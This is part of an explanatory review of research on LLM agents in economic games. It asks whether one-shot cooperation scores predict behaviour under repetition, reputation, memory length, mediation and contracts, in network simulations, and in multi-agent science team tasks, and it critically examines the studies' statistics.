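The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved together. A score of 0% means they earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this share equals the cooperation rate because every cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total. The figures cover every combination of the six models, including each model with copies of itself.

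| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 10% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 67% | 4% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 81% | 67% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 78% | 71% | 80% |

The one-shot results in the first row do not predict the results in the other rows. They all lie between 3% and 10%, while the results with an added feature range from 2% to 89%. They also don't indicate which game each addition will help most. Repetition raises the share by about 80 percentage points in the trust game but only 30 in the traveller's dilemma. Public goods has the lowest one-shot result and the highest result with contracts.

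Tewolde and colleagues use game theory to prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation under each type of addition, if future rounds are likely enough in repeated games and records are complete enough in games with changing partners. The proof shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict how often it will happen.

### When partners change

When the models no longer kept the same partner, cooperation fell from an average of 59% of the possible gain to 32%. In theory, a public record can replace a lasting relationship, because an agent that cheats one partner can expect the next one to punish it. The models did punish defectors, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

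The fuller record made matters slightly worse, lowering the average from 32% to 23%. Such a record can help an agent tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment, but only if the agent works through who did what to whom. This may have been too hard for the models, or the prompt may have presented the record in a confusing way.

With changing partners and the simpler record, the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when the game was likely to last longer. Cooperation was 54% when another round had a 70% chance of following, 41% at 80% and 32% at 90%. This is odd, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. With a fixed partner, the corresponding rates were 86%, 77% and 84%, so the expected length of the game made little difference.

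The stag hunt results suggest that the models can cooperate with strangers when they have no incentive to defect. The models averaged 3.7 out of 5 points in one-shot play, 4.8 with a fixed partner, and almost 5 with changing partners and the simpler record. Changing partners reduced cooperation in the dilemmas, where players can gain by defecting, but not in the stag hunt.

For the bicycle maker's agent, this is the difference between buying from a few regular suppliers and buying in an open market with seller ratings. On average in these experiments, ratings increased cooperation about half as much as a long relationship did. They hardly increased it at all in the traveller's dilemma, the game that most resembles a price war.

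### How the models ranked

Every model except GPT-4o almost always defected in the one-shot games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time. The table ranks the models by their own average earnings across the four games, with 1 the highest. "Reputation" refers to the simpler record.

| Model | One-shot cooperation | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
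|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About half | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | Almost none | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | Almost none | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Almost none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B | Almost none | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A developer who picked the most cooperative one-shot player would have chosen the model that earned least in three of the four settings. The other five models' one-shot scores were too close to rank. Gemini without reasoning and Qwen nearly trade places at the top and bottom of the ranking between the repetition and reputation settings, so even a test of repeated play with one partner might mislead somebody choosing an agent for an open market. However, many of the gaps are small and Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so the reversal is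 suggestive at best.

A generous agent earns little among agents that exploit it, so low earnings don't necessarily mean low cooperation. But generosity doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's results. The models answered with a probability for each option, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one option was always better but still mixed the two to "stay unpredictable". An agent that flips a coin in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time, so part of GPT-4o's one-shot score may reflect a mistaken idea of good strategy instead of concern for its partner. The same habit would hurt its results under mediation, where it often failed to delegate although delegating was the better choice.

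Agents using contracts need to write good ones and protect themselves under bad ones. These are separate abilities, and a one-shot dilemma tests neither. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, most proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder, and only Claude reliably wrote contracts that made cooperation stable, succeeding 83% of the time against 50–67% for the other models. Yet Claude came fifth in overall earnings with contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed, although this figure varied greatly between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

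### When users switch to the models that earn more

People who deploy agents will probably drop those that do badly. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and calculating how their shares would change if better earners gradually replaced worse ones. The calculation used the payoffs from matches already played, so the models themselves did not change.

In the one-shot games, the cooperative model died out, and the share of the possible gain achieved fell from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, that share rose to 99–100%. The method doesn't work for reputation, where an agent's results depend on a series of different partners.

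The same competitive pressure therefore eliminated cooperation in one setting and made it nearly universal in the others. This is probably because occasional defectors lose business in a repeated game, and once they are rare, the remaining agents can cooperate safely. Real competition could differ, since developers also change their models and new kinds of exploiters can enter. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one-shot defection as a forecast of how a market of selfish agents will develop.

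### From no memory to eighty rounds

Tewolde and colleagues showed their models only the last three rounds, but a deployed agent may have access to months of messages and invoices. *The Memory Curse* tested how a longer record affects cooperation. Copies of seven open-weight models played the same four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and were told to maximise their long-run earnings. The researchers varied only how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

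With no visible history, neither agent can react to what the other has done, so the researchers treat these rounds as independent one-shot games, although the prompt still described a repeated game. This allows a comparison of each model's one-shot play with its play under a long memory. The averages and rank correlations below come from the published rates for each model.

| | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds | Rank correlation, no history and 80 rounds | Rank correlation, 2 and 80 rounds |
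|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 98% | 87% | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| Public goods | 14% | 78% | 51% | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 31% | 74% | 39% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Trust game | 4% | 58% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The rise from no history to two rounds fits the theory. Tit for tat uses only the other player's last move, and a 99% chance of another round is far above the threshold for cooperation. The later fall is harder to explain, because an agent with 80 rounds of history could ignore all but the last two and should then do no worse than an agent with only two.

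On average, the no-history ranking predicted the 80-round ranking poorly, and in the prisoner's dilemma the two were negatively correlated. Mistral-7B was the most cooperative model in that game without history, at 82%, and the second least cooperative with 80 rounds, at 85%. Gemma-3-12B went from 3% to 100%. A repeated game with two visible rounds predicted the 80-round ranking better in three of the four games and equally well in the trust game. With only seven models, a rank correlation would need to be about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The two-round and 80-round rankings correlated perfectly in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because five models tied at 100% in both conditions.

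An intervention can also greatly change a one-shot score without affecting longer play, as it did with Gemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma cooperated in 99.9% of no-history rounds when it answered directly, but in 2.7% when asked to reason first. Once it could see even one past round, it cooperated every time, with or without reasoning.

### Which models declined

The researchers found that cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and they call this fall the *memory curse*. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two open models from OpenAI, became less cooperative in all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 92% of the time with a record of two rounds and 21% with a record of 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated throughout the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game and from 93% to 7% in the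 trust game.

Even the most robust models had a game in which their cooperation fell sharply. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in three games whenever it had any history, but in the trust game its cooperation fell from 51% with two rounds to 7% with 80. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B held up well in the trust game but fell from 89% to 8% in the traveller's dilemma. Six of the seven models still cooperated at least 85% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds of history, so testing long memory only in that game would have missed most of the decline.

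All seven of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer and larger ones may handle long records better. Tewolde and colleagues tested leading models of late 2025 and found that changing the visible history between two and four rounds made little difference with a fixed partner. Most of the decline in the longer experiment came with histories longer than four rounds, so their result doesn't show whether stronger models avoid it.

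### Why a longer record might hurt

The proposed cause is that a long memory keeps old defections in the prompt. One agent defects, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates. Both acts soon drop out of a two-round memory, so the pair can start again, but an 80-round memory keeps them in the prompt for the next 80 rounds, and each further retaliation adds to the record. The researchers compare this to holding a grudge, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people also cooperated less when they could remember too much.

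The researchers edited the record of past rounds to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the length of the prompt can't be the main problem. However, the edit also gave each agent good reason to expect cooperation from its partner. The recovery therefore doesn't show whether the agents had been retaliating for old defections or responding sensibly to a partner that really was defecting.

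The researchers also paired agents with different memory lengths. In the trust game, a copy of Llama 4 Scout with a memory of two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner, a copy with a memory of 80 rounds. In a three-player public goods game, adding long-memory agents reduced the group's total earnings. A developer's choice of memory settings can therefore give copies of one model different dispositions, even though they would all get the same one-shot score.

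The evidence about how the agents reasoned is weaker. As the record grew, they wrote less about trust and long-term benefit, while writing about as much about risk and betrayal. Agents in combinations that kept cooperating used more forward-looking language. But an agent that has decided to defect will naturally write less about cooperation, whatever led to the decision.

To test the link more directly, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma and from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma. This is an encouraging sign that an intervention in one game can carry over to others, but 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply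 have learned to cooperate. The researchers also tested it only with copies of itself. In that setting, an agent that always cooperates would do as well as one that reasons ahead, but it would do badly against an exploiter.

Removing explicit reasoning often increased cooperation, but not always. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly, compared with 7% of rounds when it reasoned first. But even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% to 25% as its visible history grew from two rounds to 80. In the public goods game with 80 rounds of history, Gemma never contributed when it answered directly, but contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned.

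Instead of supplying a full transcript, developers can give a deployed agent a summary or let it search for relevant events. Whether this avoids the problem probably depends on what the summary keeps. A note that a supplier "has missed eleven deliveries" could keep the agent uncooperative more effectively than the original emails would. The agent could become cooperative again if the note instead recorded that the supplier has been punctual since a change of warehouse.

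### The right average for the wrong reasons

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reproducing how much people cooperate makes a simulation trustworthy. The study repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In each round, players made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all their neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 units. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing, and if both defected, neither earned anything.

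The researchers placed agents in a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and in an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. They first tested nine open-weight models on the lattice and kept a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to people's. Its cooperation declined early and then levelled off, as people's had. Like people, it cooperated about equally in the two networks.

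The table compares how often people and agents cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points. In the "reshuffled" condition, players got new neighbours every round.

| | People: average (spread) | Agents: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
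| Irregular, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In three of the four conditions, the agents differed from one another much less than the people did. People generally cooperated more after more of their neighbours had cooperated, but on the lattice, agents that had just defected cooperated less after more of their neighbours had cooperated.

The match in averages is less impressive because the researchers chose the model for it. If nine models had averages spread evenly from 0% to 100%, at least one would fall within about six percentage points of any target, however it reached its decisions. Testing the chosen model on the second network and on reshuffled neighbours is a fairer check because the researchers didn't use those results to choose it.

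Groups that behave differently can also have the same average cooperation rate. A group cooperates 40% of the time if every agent cooperates in 40% of rounds, or if 40% of the agents always cooperate and the rest never do. If agents can then drop partners, the cooperators in the second group can find one another and stop playing with defectors, but switching partners doesn't help agents in the first group because they all cooperate equally often. A forecast based on the average would be the same for both groups, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

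Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the language model agents with simulated players that chose at random and cooperated at the average human rate. In the irregular network with fixed neighbours, the random players came closer than the agents to the human range of individual behaviour. Yet such players would not be useful for predicting how people respond to a new rule, even though they match the human average.

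Reshuffling neighbours lowered people's cooperation by about 8 percentage points in both networks. It lowered the agents' cooperation by 5 points on the lattice but raised it by 5 in the irregular network. Using the agents to predict how people respond to changing partners would therefore have given the wrong direction in the irregular network. The agent figures appear to come from one run per condition, so the size of the error is uncertain.

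The chosen model also seems to be the Llama 4 Scout used in the memory experiment. When it could see one past round in that experiment, it cooperated with a copy of itself in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. On the lattice, where it also saw only the previous round, it cooperated 29% of the time. The network experiment's payoffs should make cooperation between two players easier, since the threshold formula gives 0.3 for them and 0.5 for the memory experiment's payoffs. But an agent with four neighbours can't punish one without hurting the other three. Having several partners at once may therefore matter more than the payoffs, although the prompts also differed.

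### Messages and rival teams

Tewolde and colleagues did not test adding ordinary conversation, because talk alone can't change the best choice in a one-shot dilemma. But even a short message can help in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by breaking a promise to cooperate if the others keep theirs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let agents send one word before a four-player stag hunt, and cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3%.

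The same kind of message can do harm in other games. In Cobben and colleagues' Chicken stories, text about exchanging messages increased the number of crashes. Whether talking helps therefore depends on what the agents need from each other, such as reassurance, a binding promise or a decision about who gives way. A low score in a stag hunt without communication could simply mean that the agents had no way to reassure one another.

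Experience in a group can also change how agents treat strangers. In the tournament described in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, agents belonged to competing teams. Combining repeated play within teams with rivalry between teams raised both overall cooperation and cooperation at first meetings. One-shot and longer-run cooperation rose together because the setting changed both. The one-shot score therefore partly depended on the agents' situation, as it did for people who had just played many repeated games.

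### How large the effects were

The studies use different measures, so effect sizes can be compared only within a study. "Gain" is the share of the possible gain from cooperation, and "rate" is the cooperation rate.

| Feature changed | Study | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meeting → repeated play with one partner | Tewolde and colleagues | Up | Gain from 7% to 59% |
| Fixed partner → new partners with a simple record | Tewolde and colleagues | Down | Gain from 59% to 32% |
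| Simple record → fuller record | Tewolde and colleagues | Down | Gain from 32% to 23% |
| One-shot game → one-shot game with a mediator | Tewolde and colleagues | Up | Gain from 7% to 70% |
| One-shot game → one-shot game with contracts | Tewolde and colleagues | Up | Gain from 7% to 80% |
| No visible history → two rounds | *The Memory Curse* | Up | Average rate from 23% to 77% |
| Two visible rounds → 80 | *The Memory Curse* | Down | Average rate from 77% to 50% |
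| Fixed neighbours → reshuffled, lattice | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Down | Rate from 29% to 24% |
| Fixed neighbours → reshuffled, irregular network | Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Up | Rate from 31% to 36% |
| Silence → one-word message in a stag hunt | Madmoun and Lahlou | Up | Rate from 0% to 48.3% |

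## Direct tests of whether game scores predict team performance

A direct test has to put the same models through both the games and the team tasks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, found no earlier study that had compared play in economic games with performance on realistic team tasks. It tested 41 open-weight models in six games, then had teams of agents running each model analyse data and write scientific reports. The results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion, which is that the games robustly predict how well the teams do and could serve as an inexpensive test before deployment.

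### Six games

Ten players, in two groups of five, play each game. One game lasts ten rounds and the others last three. Players see what happened in earlier rounds. The researchers ran each game 50 times per model and recorded the model's average choice.

- **Weakest-Link.** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort of all ten players, minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10 points. If one player drops to 3, the other nine lose 4 points each.
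- **Commons.** Each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. What remains triples and goes to all ten players in equal shares. Each player gets 30 tokens if nobody takes any, and 10 if everyone takes the maximum.
- **Commons with sanctions.** After the same choice, players can pay 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group.
- **Collective Risk.** Over ten rounds, the players must contribute 100 tokens in total. If they fall short, they face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. One token per player per round is enough.
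- **O-Ring.** Each player withdraws up to 10 units from a common pool to do productive work, and pays for each unit. Both groups must produce enough, or nobody gets a reward. The qualities of the members' work multiply together, so a single player who does nothing ruins the result for all ten.
- **Public goods.** Players divide 10 tokens between themselves, a pool for their own group, and a pool for everyone.

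All of these games are repeated, and none is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. The two commons games and the public goods game are many-player relatives of the prisoner's dilemma. In the commons, for example, taking one more token gains a player 0.7 tokens but reduces the other nine players' combined earnings by 2.7. In Weakest-Link, by contrast, a player who expects everyone else to choose 10 earns the most by also choosing 10. Even a perfect result in this study would therefore be weak evidence that one-shot scores predict team performance. The researchers have released their data, so somebody could repeat the analysis with only first-round choices, which are closer to one-shot play.

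Some scores may not measure cooperation. Three small models, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B, took nearly the maximum from the commons, which looks selfish. They also chose nearly the maximum effort in Weakest-Link, which looks cooperative, and contributed about nine tokens per round in Collective Risk, where one would have been enough. A tendency to choose high numbers would explain all three results. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 took about half the maximum from the commons and contributed between 1 and 2.1 tokens per round in Collective Risk.

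The prompts may have added some confusion. The public goods prompt in the study's appendix describes a group of eight, but the groups had five members. If the models read that number, each token put in the group pool would have seemed to return 0.25 tokens to the player who contributed it, when it actually returned 0.4.

### The team task

Each science project began with an artificial data set whose true patterns the researchers knew. The data sets covered animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. The data team cleaned and described the data, the modelling team built a predictive model, the evaluation team tested it, and the writing team wrote the report. Agents could run code, pass documents on, send messages and ask another team to redo its work.

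All four teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, which paid for the text the agents read and wrote. When 30% remained, the agents received a warning to finish concisely, and at 15% they had to stop. The researchers varied the budget, whether agents could see it, the size of the teams and the prompt. They ran each of 3,473 combinations of model and conditions about five times, for a total of 17,388 runs.

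GPT-5.4 mini then scored each report from 0 to 1 on three outcomes:

- **Accuracy** is how well the report captures the true patterns in the data.
- **Quality** is how rigorous and well presented the analysis is.
- **Completeness** is how many of seven required sections have real content.

A second model, from Google, scored 1,239 of the combinations. Its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.88 for quality, 0.83 for completeness and 0.59 for accuracy. Two human experts rated 50 reports, and GPT-5.4 mini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on the original five-point scale.

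### The statistical model

The analysis has two levels. The first allows for chance in the game scores:

observed average of model *i* in game *g* ~ Normal(θ*ᵢg*, SE²)

Here θ*ᵢg* is the model's true tendency in that game, which nobody observes directly. SE is the standard error of the observed average, which shrinks as the researchers run more games. The symbol ~ means the observed average follows a bell curve around the true tendency. If a model's play is erratic, the analysis pulls its estimated tendency towards the average of all models.

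The second level links these tendencies to the reports:

score of model *i* in condition *k* ~ Normal(α + β·θ*ᵢ* + γ·x*ₖ* + δ·b*ᵢ*, τ²)

- α is a baseline score.
- β·θ*ᵢ* adds up the model's six game tendencies, each multiplied by its own weight. These six weights are the study's main results.
- γ·x*ₖ* adjusts for the conditions, such as the budget and the science task.
- δ·b*ᵢ* adjusts for five features of the model: its size, whether it is a reasoning version, and its scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics.
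- τ is the typical size of whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

Adjusting for ability scores matters because a capable model might do well in both the games and the science task without being cooperative. The researchers accept that this can't rule out every shared cause, and they describe their results as predictive associations rather than causal effects.

### What the weights show

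The table gives the expected change in each report score when a model's choice in a game is one standard deviation higher and everything else in the equation stays the same. The asterisk marks the only figure whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Choice in the game | Is a higher value cooperative? | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in Weakest-Link | Yes | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
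| Contribution in Collective Risk | Yes, up to about 1 token | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contribution to own group in public goods | Yes | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking in the commons | No | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Taking in the commons with sanctions | No | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Withdrawal in O-Ring | Up to 6 units | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

If general cooperativeness improved team performance, the first three rows would be positive and the next two negative. No row has the expected sign for all three outcomes. When the outcome is report completeness, four of these five rows have the wrong sign and the fifth is too uncertain to judge. With the other scores held equal, models that gave more, tried harder or took less under sanctions tended to write less complete reports.

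O-Ring is the only game whose weights all have the same sign, and Kumar and colleagues treat it as their most consistent predictor. A player in this game works for its team by withdrawing units, which are deducted from its own score, yet they read high withdrawal as a sign of greed or disengagement. If all ten players withdraw 5 units each, the project fails and everyone loses 5 points. If they all withdraw 6, it succeeds and everyone gains 14. Withdrawing more than 6 is wasteful, and if a whole group does it, they can drain enough of the pool to make the other group fail. A linear fit can't distinguish models that overspend from models that do their share, so the negative weights are hard to interpret as a penalty for uncooperative play.

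In predicting quality, the plain commons game has a weight of +0.651 and the version with sanctions has a weight of −0.520. The researchers suggest that what matters is whether a model restrains itself when others can punish it. But the two scores may overlap so much that the analysis can't separate their effects reliably. When two predictors are nearly identical, large weights of opposite sign can mostly cancel out and still fit the data. These weights imply an expected gain in quality of only 0.13 for a model one standard deviation above average in both games, but a gain of 1.17 for a model one above in the plain commons and one below in the version with sanctions, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 1.

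An ordinary test of instruction following was a more consistent predictor than most of the games. Its weights were +0.005 for accuracy, +0.084 for quality and +0.057 for completeness, and all three intervals exclude zero. The complete equation accounts for 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. Those percentages include the contributions of the ability scores and the conditions, so they don't measure how much the games add.

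### How much 41 models can show

A model's game scores are the same in all its science runs, so the second equation's 3,473 observations contain only 41 different sets of game scores. The equation also fits eleven weights to features that vary only between models, six for the games and five for size and ability. It has no separate term for each model to account for lasting strengths and weaknesses that the eleven features miss.

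Suppose that model A is generous in the games and model B is not, and that each writes 100 reports. A's reports average 0.7 for completeness and B's average 0.6. With so many reports, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but A may score higher because it formats its documents in a way that the next team can read, not because it is generous. The 200 reports provide only one comparison between a generous model and an ungenerous one, and collecting another thousand from the same two models would not add a second.

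Treating all the observations as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Each model has about 85 conditions on average. If lasting differences between models accounted for a quarter of the unexplained variation, the 3,473 observations would be worth only about 158 independent ones for judging a game score, because 3,473/(1 + 84 × 0.25) is 158. The correct intervals would be almost five times as wide. Even if those differences accounted for only 5% of the unexplained variation, the intervals would need to be more than twice as wide.

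The true share is unknown. If the intervals were five times as wide, for example, none of the six associations with accuracy would be distinguishable from zero. The O-Ring associations with quality and completeness would still be distinguishable from zero, as would the two opposing commons weights for quality.

Neither of the two robustness tests in the appendices addresses this problem. One compares two wordings of the game prompts and finds almost no difference in play. The other estimates the game tendencies first and then relates them to the reports, so that the report scores can't influence those estimates. Every weight keeps its sign, though two lose their statistical support and one gains it. The commons weights for quality shrink from +0.651 to +0.418 and from −0.520 to −0.261. But this test still treats repeated reports from one model the same way the original analysis does.

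The 41 models are also less varied than their number suggests. Fifteen are versions of Qwen, and several pairs share the same weights and differ only in whether reasoning is on. The sample does cover 12 families, a big improvement on the studies Affonso criticises for testing three to seven models from one or two providers. Testing so few providers makes it hard to separate a model's behaviour from its provider's training choices. The regression on game play includes a term for each family, but the regression on reports does not.

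Some models contributed far more data than others. One small Granite model contributed 179 conditions, while the largest Gemma 4 model contributed only 6. Four of the five models with the highest knowledge scores together contributed 43 conditions, just over 1% of the total. The results therefore mostly describe weaker models. A developer choosing among leading models would also face the restriction of range discussed earlier.

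Reanalyzing the data could answer the question better than the published analysis does. A researcher could average each model's report scores, combine the games into one or two measures chosen in advance, and compare the resulting 41 pairs of numbers. A simple correlation of about 0.31 would be statistically significant. The researcher could also leave out one model family at a time and predict its scores from the others. This would test whether the games can rank models that weren't used to set the weights, which is what a developer would need them to do for a new model.

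### A team with nothing to fight over

The agents in the science task depend on each other, since a poor data description makes every later step harder. But they have little reason to act selfishly, because no agent has its own score and all are told to produce a good report. The shared budget could have created a conflict if one team's spending had left too little for the next, but most teams spent far less than it allowed. A typical run cost about $0.15 at the study's prices, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only the two Qwen3.6 models averaged more than $0.50 per run.

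Consistent with this, neither a larger budget nor hiding the budget from the agents had a detectable effect on any of the three outcomes. Some teams on the smallest budget may have received the warning to finish early, but in most runs the budget was not a common pool that agents could exhaust.

Poor reports therefore probably came more from competence failures than from selfish choices. GPT-5.4 mini's average accuracy score was only about 0.26. The agents' conversations also contain little sign of competing interests, with about 22 cooperative terms per 1,000 words and 0.2 self-interested ones. Models that played the games more cooperatively did not use significantly more cooperative language with their teammates. Word counts can miss subtler differences, but these counts don't support the idea that a cooperative disposition links play in the games to the quality of the reports.

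The median run also lasted about ten minutes, so the agents did not have time to build reputations or find out whether a colleague who cut corners once would do so again. For the bicycle maker's agent, such a run would be closer to preparing one purchasing report with colleagues from the same firm than to dealing for weeks with suppliers who want a higher price.

### Is a game the cheaper screen?

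One pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. About 20 passes were enough for stable game scores, so a complete profile takes about half an hour, roughly as long as three science runs. A developer can reuse the profile for many jobs.

Three real runs are a strong alternative to a game profile, though, because they measure the outcome directly. Suppose a single science run has a reliability of 0.25 as a measure of a model's usual performance. The average of three runs then has a reliability of 0.5 and a correlation of about 0.71 with usual performance. A game profile that takes the same half hour would need a correlation above that to be the better choice.

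The games make more sense for work that a developer can't try out before choosing a model, such as a month of negotiations. But the developer also has to know how to weigh the six scores for that kind of work, and the weights changed sign even between three ratings of the same report. Finding the weights for the science task took more than 17,000 runs, or about 3,000 hours at the median run length. The games take little computing to play, but until researchers show that one set of weights holds for several kinds of work, using the scores also requires the computing to find the weights.

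### Theory-of-mind prompting

The same study also tests whether an intervention that improves play in the games improves the agents' work. In both settings, the researchers prompted some agents to use theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend.

The prompt moved play in the games slightly towards the best outcome for the group. It lowered the average score by 0.035 on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the self-interested one. Asking models to reason step by step had no detectable effect.

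| | Effect of the theory-of-mind prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best group outcome in the games | −0.035 | −0.040 to −0.030 |
| Accuracy of reports | +0.002 | −0.001 to +0.006 |
| Quality of reports | −0.001 | −0.008 to +0.007 |
| Completeness of reports | +0.023 | +0.009 to +0.038 |

This comparison is more reliable than the weights for the games because the same model could work with and without the prompt, which makes a model's lasting strengths less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. The intervals for accuracy and quality allow at most tiny benefits, but completeness improved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

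A prompt that made play more cooperative also made reports slightly more complete, even though models that played more cooperatively mostly wrote less complete reports. The prompt's effect on play is an average over six games, so the conflict is not exact.

Kumar and colleagues compared 1,159 runs that differed only in the prompt, looking for changes in how the teams worked together. The prompt made no significant difference to how documents passed between teams. They suggest that models may be able to reason about others in a simple game but fail to use that ability while also analysing data and managing several stages of a project. Stronger models might make better use of the prompt.

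An average over 41 models could also hide opposite effects. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel gave seven leading models identical instructions to be rational, and some model families responded in the opposite way from others. A developer who finds a prompt that helps one model would need to retest it after switching models, even for the same task.

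### Predicting play from play

Za and colleagues had more success predicting a different target, a model's decisions in new game scenarios. They collected over 200,000 decisions in such scenarios and developed a method that needs only 5 to 10 trial scenarios to make its forecasts. The method explained 51% of the variation in unseen decisions on average, and 70% at best. Explaining 51% reduces the typical error by about 30% compared with always guessing the average.

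This is useful to anyone who wants to know how a model will play many games without running them all. It also shows that the models' choices follow patterns, which any longer-range forecast would need. But both the trial scenarios and the outcomes are games, and as with the students in the London experiment, consistency across games may not extend beyond them. The researchers present their results as support for risk assessment before deployment, which would require the forecasts to hold for agents doing real tasks too.

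Za and colleagues also add to the earlier evidence that models cooperate more with partners similar to themselves. They found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as with a partner labeled a "copy", so the label was not what mattered. A model might therefore treat an unrelated supplier's agent like one of its own copies if it has reason to think the agent follows the same policy it does.

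### Questionnaires and behaviour

Psychologists' questionnaires raise the same problem as games, and researchers have compared them with models' behaviour more often. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then set them a task related to each. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (moral values).

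The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, but many changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B, an extreme case, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Scores on different tests also correlated much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

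The scores did not reliably predict how the models behaved on the related tasks. Rank correlations were weakly positive at best, and they were negative for sexism and racism, so a developer who used the questionnaire to choose a model on either trait would have tended to pick a more biased one. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women used many words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt applicants for some jobs. In several families, the larger models had lower racism scores but showed more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

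Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Something similar could happen with games, because a prisoner's dilemma is obviously about cooperation and a late invoice usually isn't. The comparison is limited, because a model answering a questionnaire gives an opinion, while a model playing a game makes a decision, which is closer to behaviour. The study also tested each questionnaire against only one task, and another task might have given a different result.

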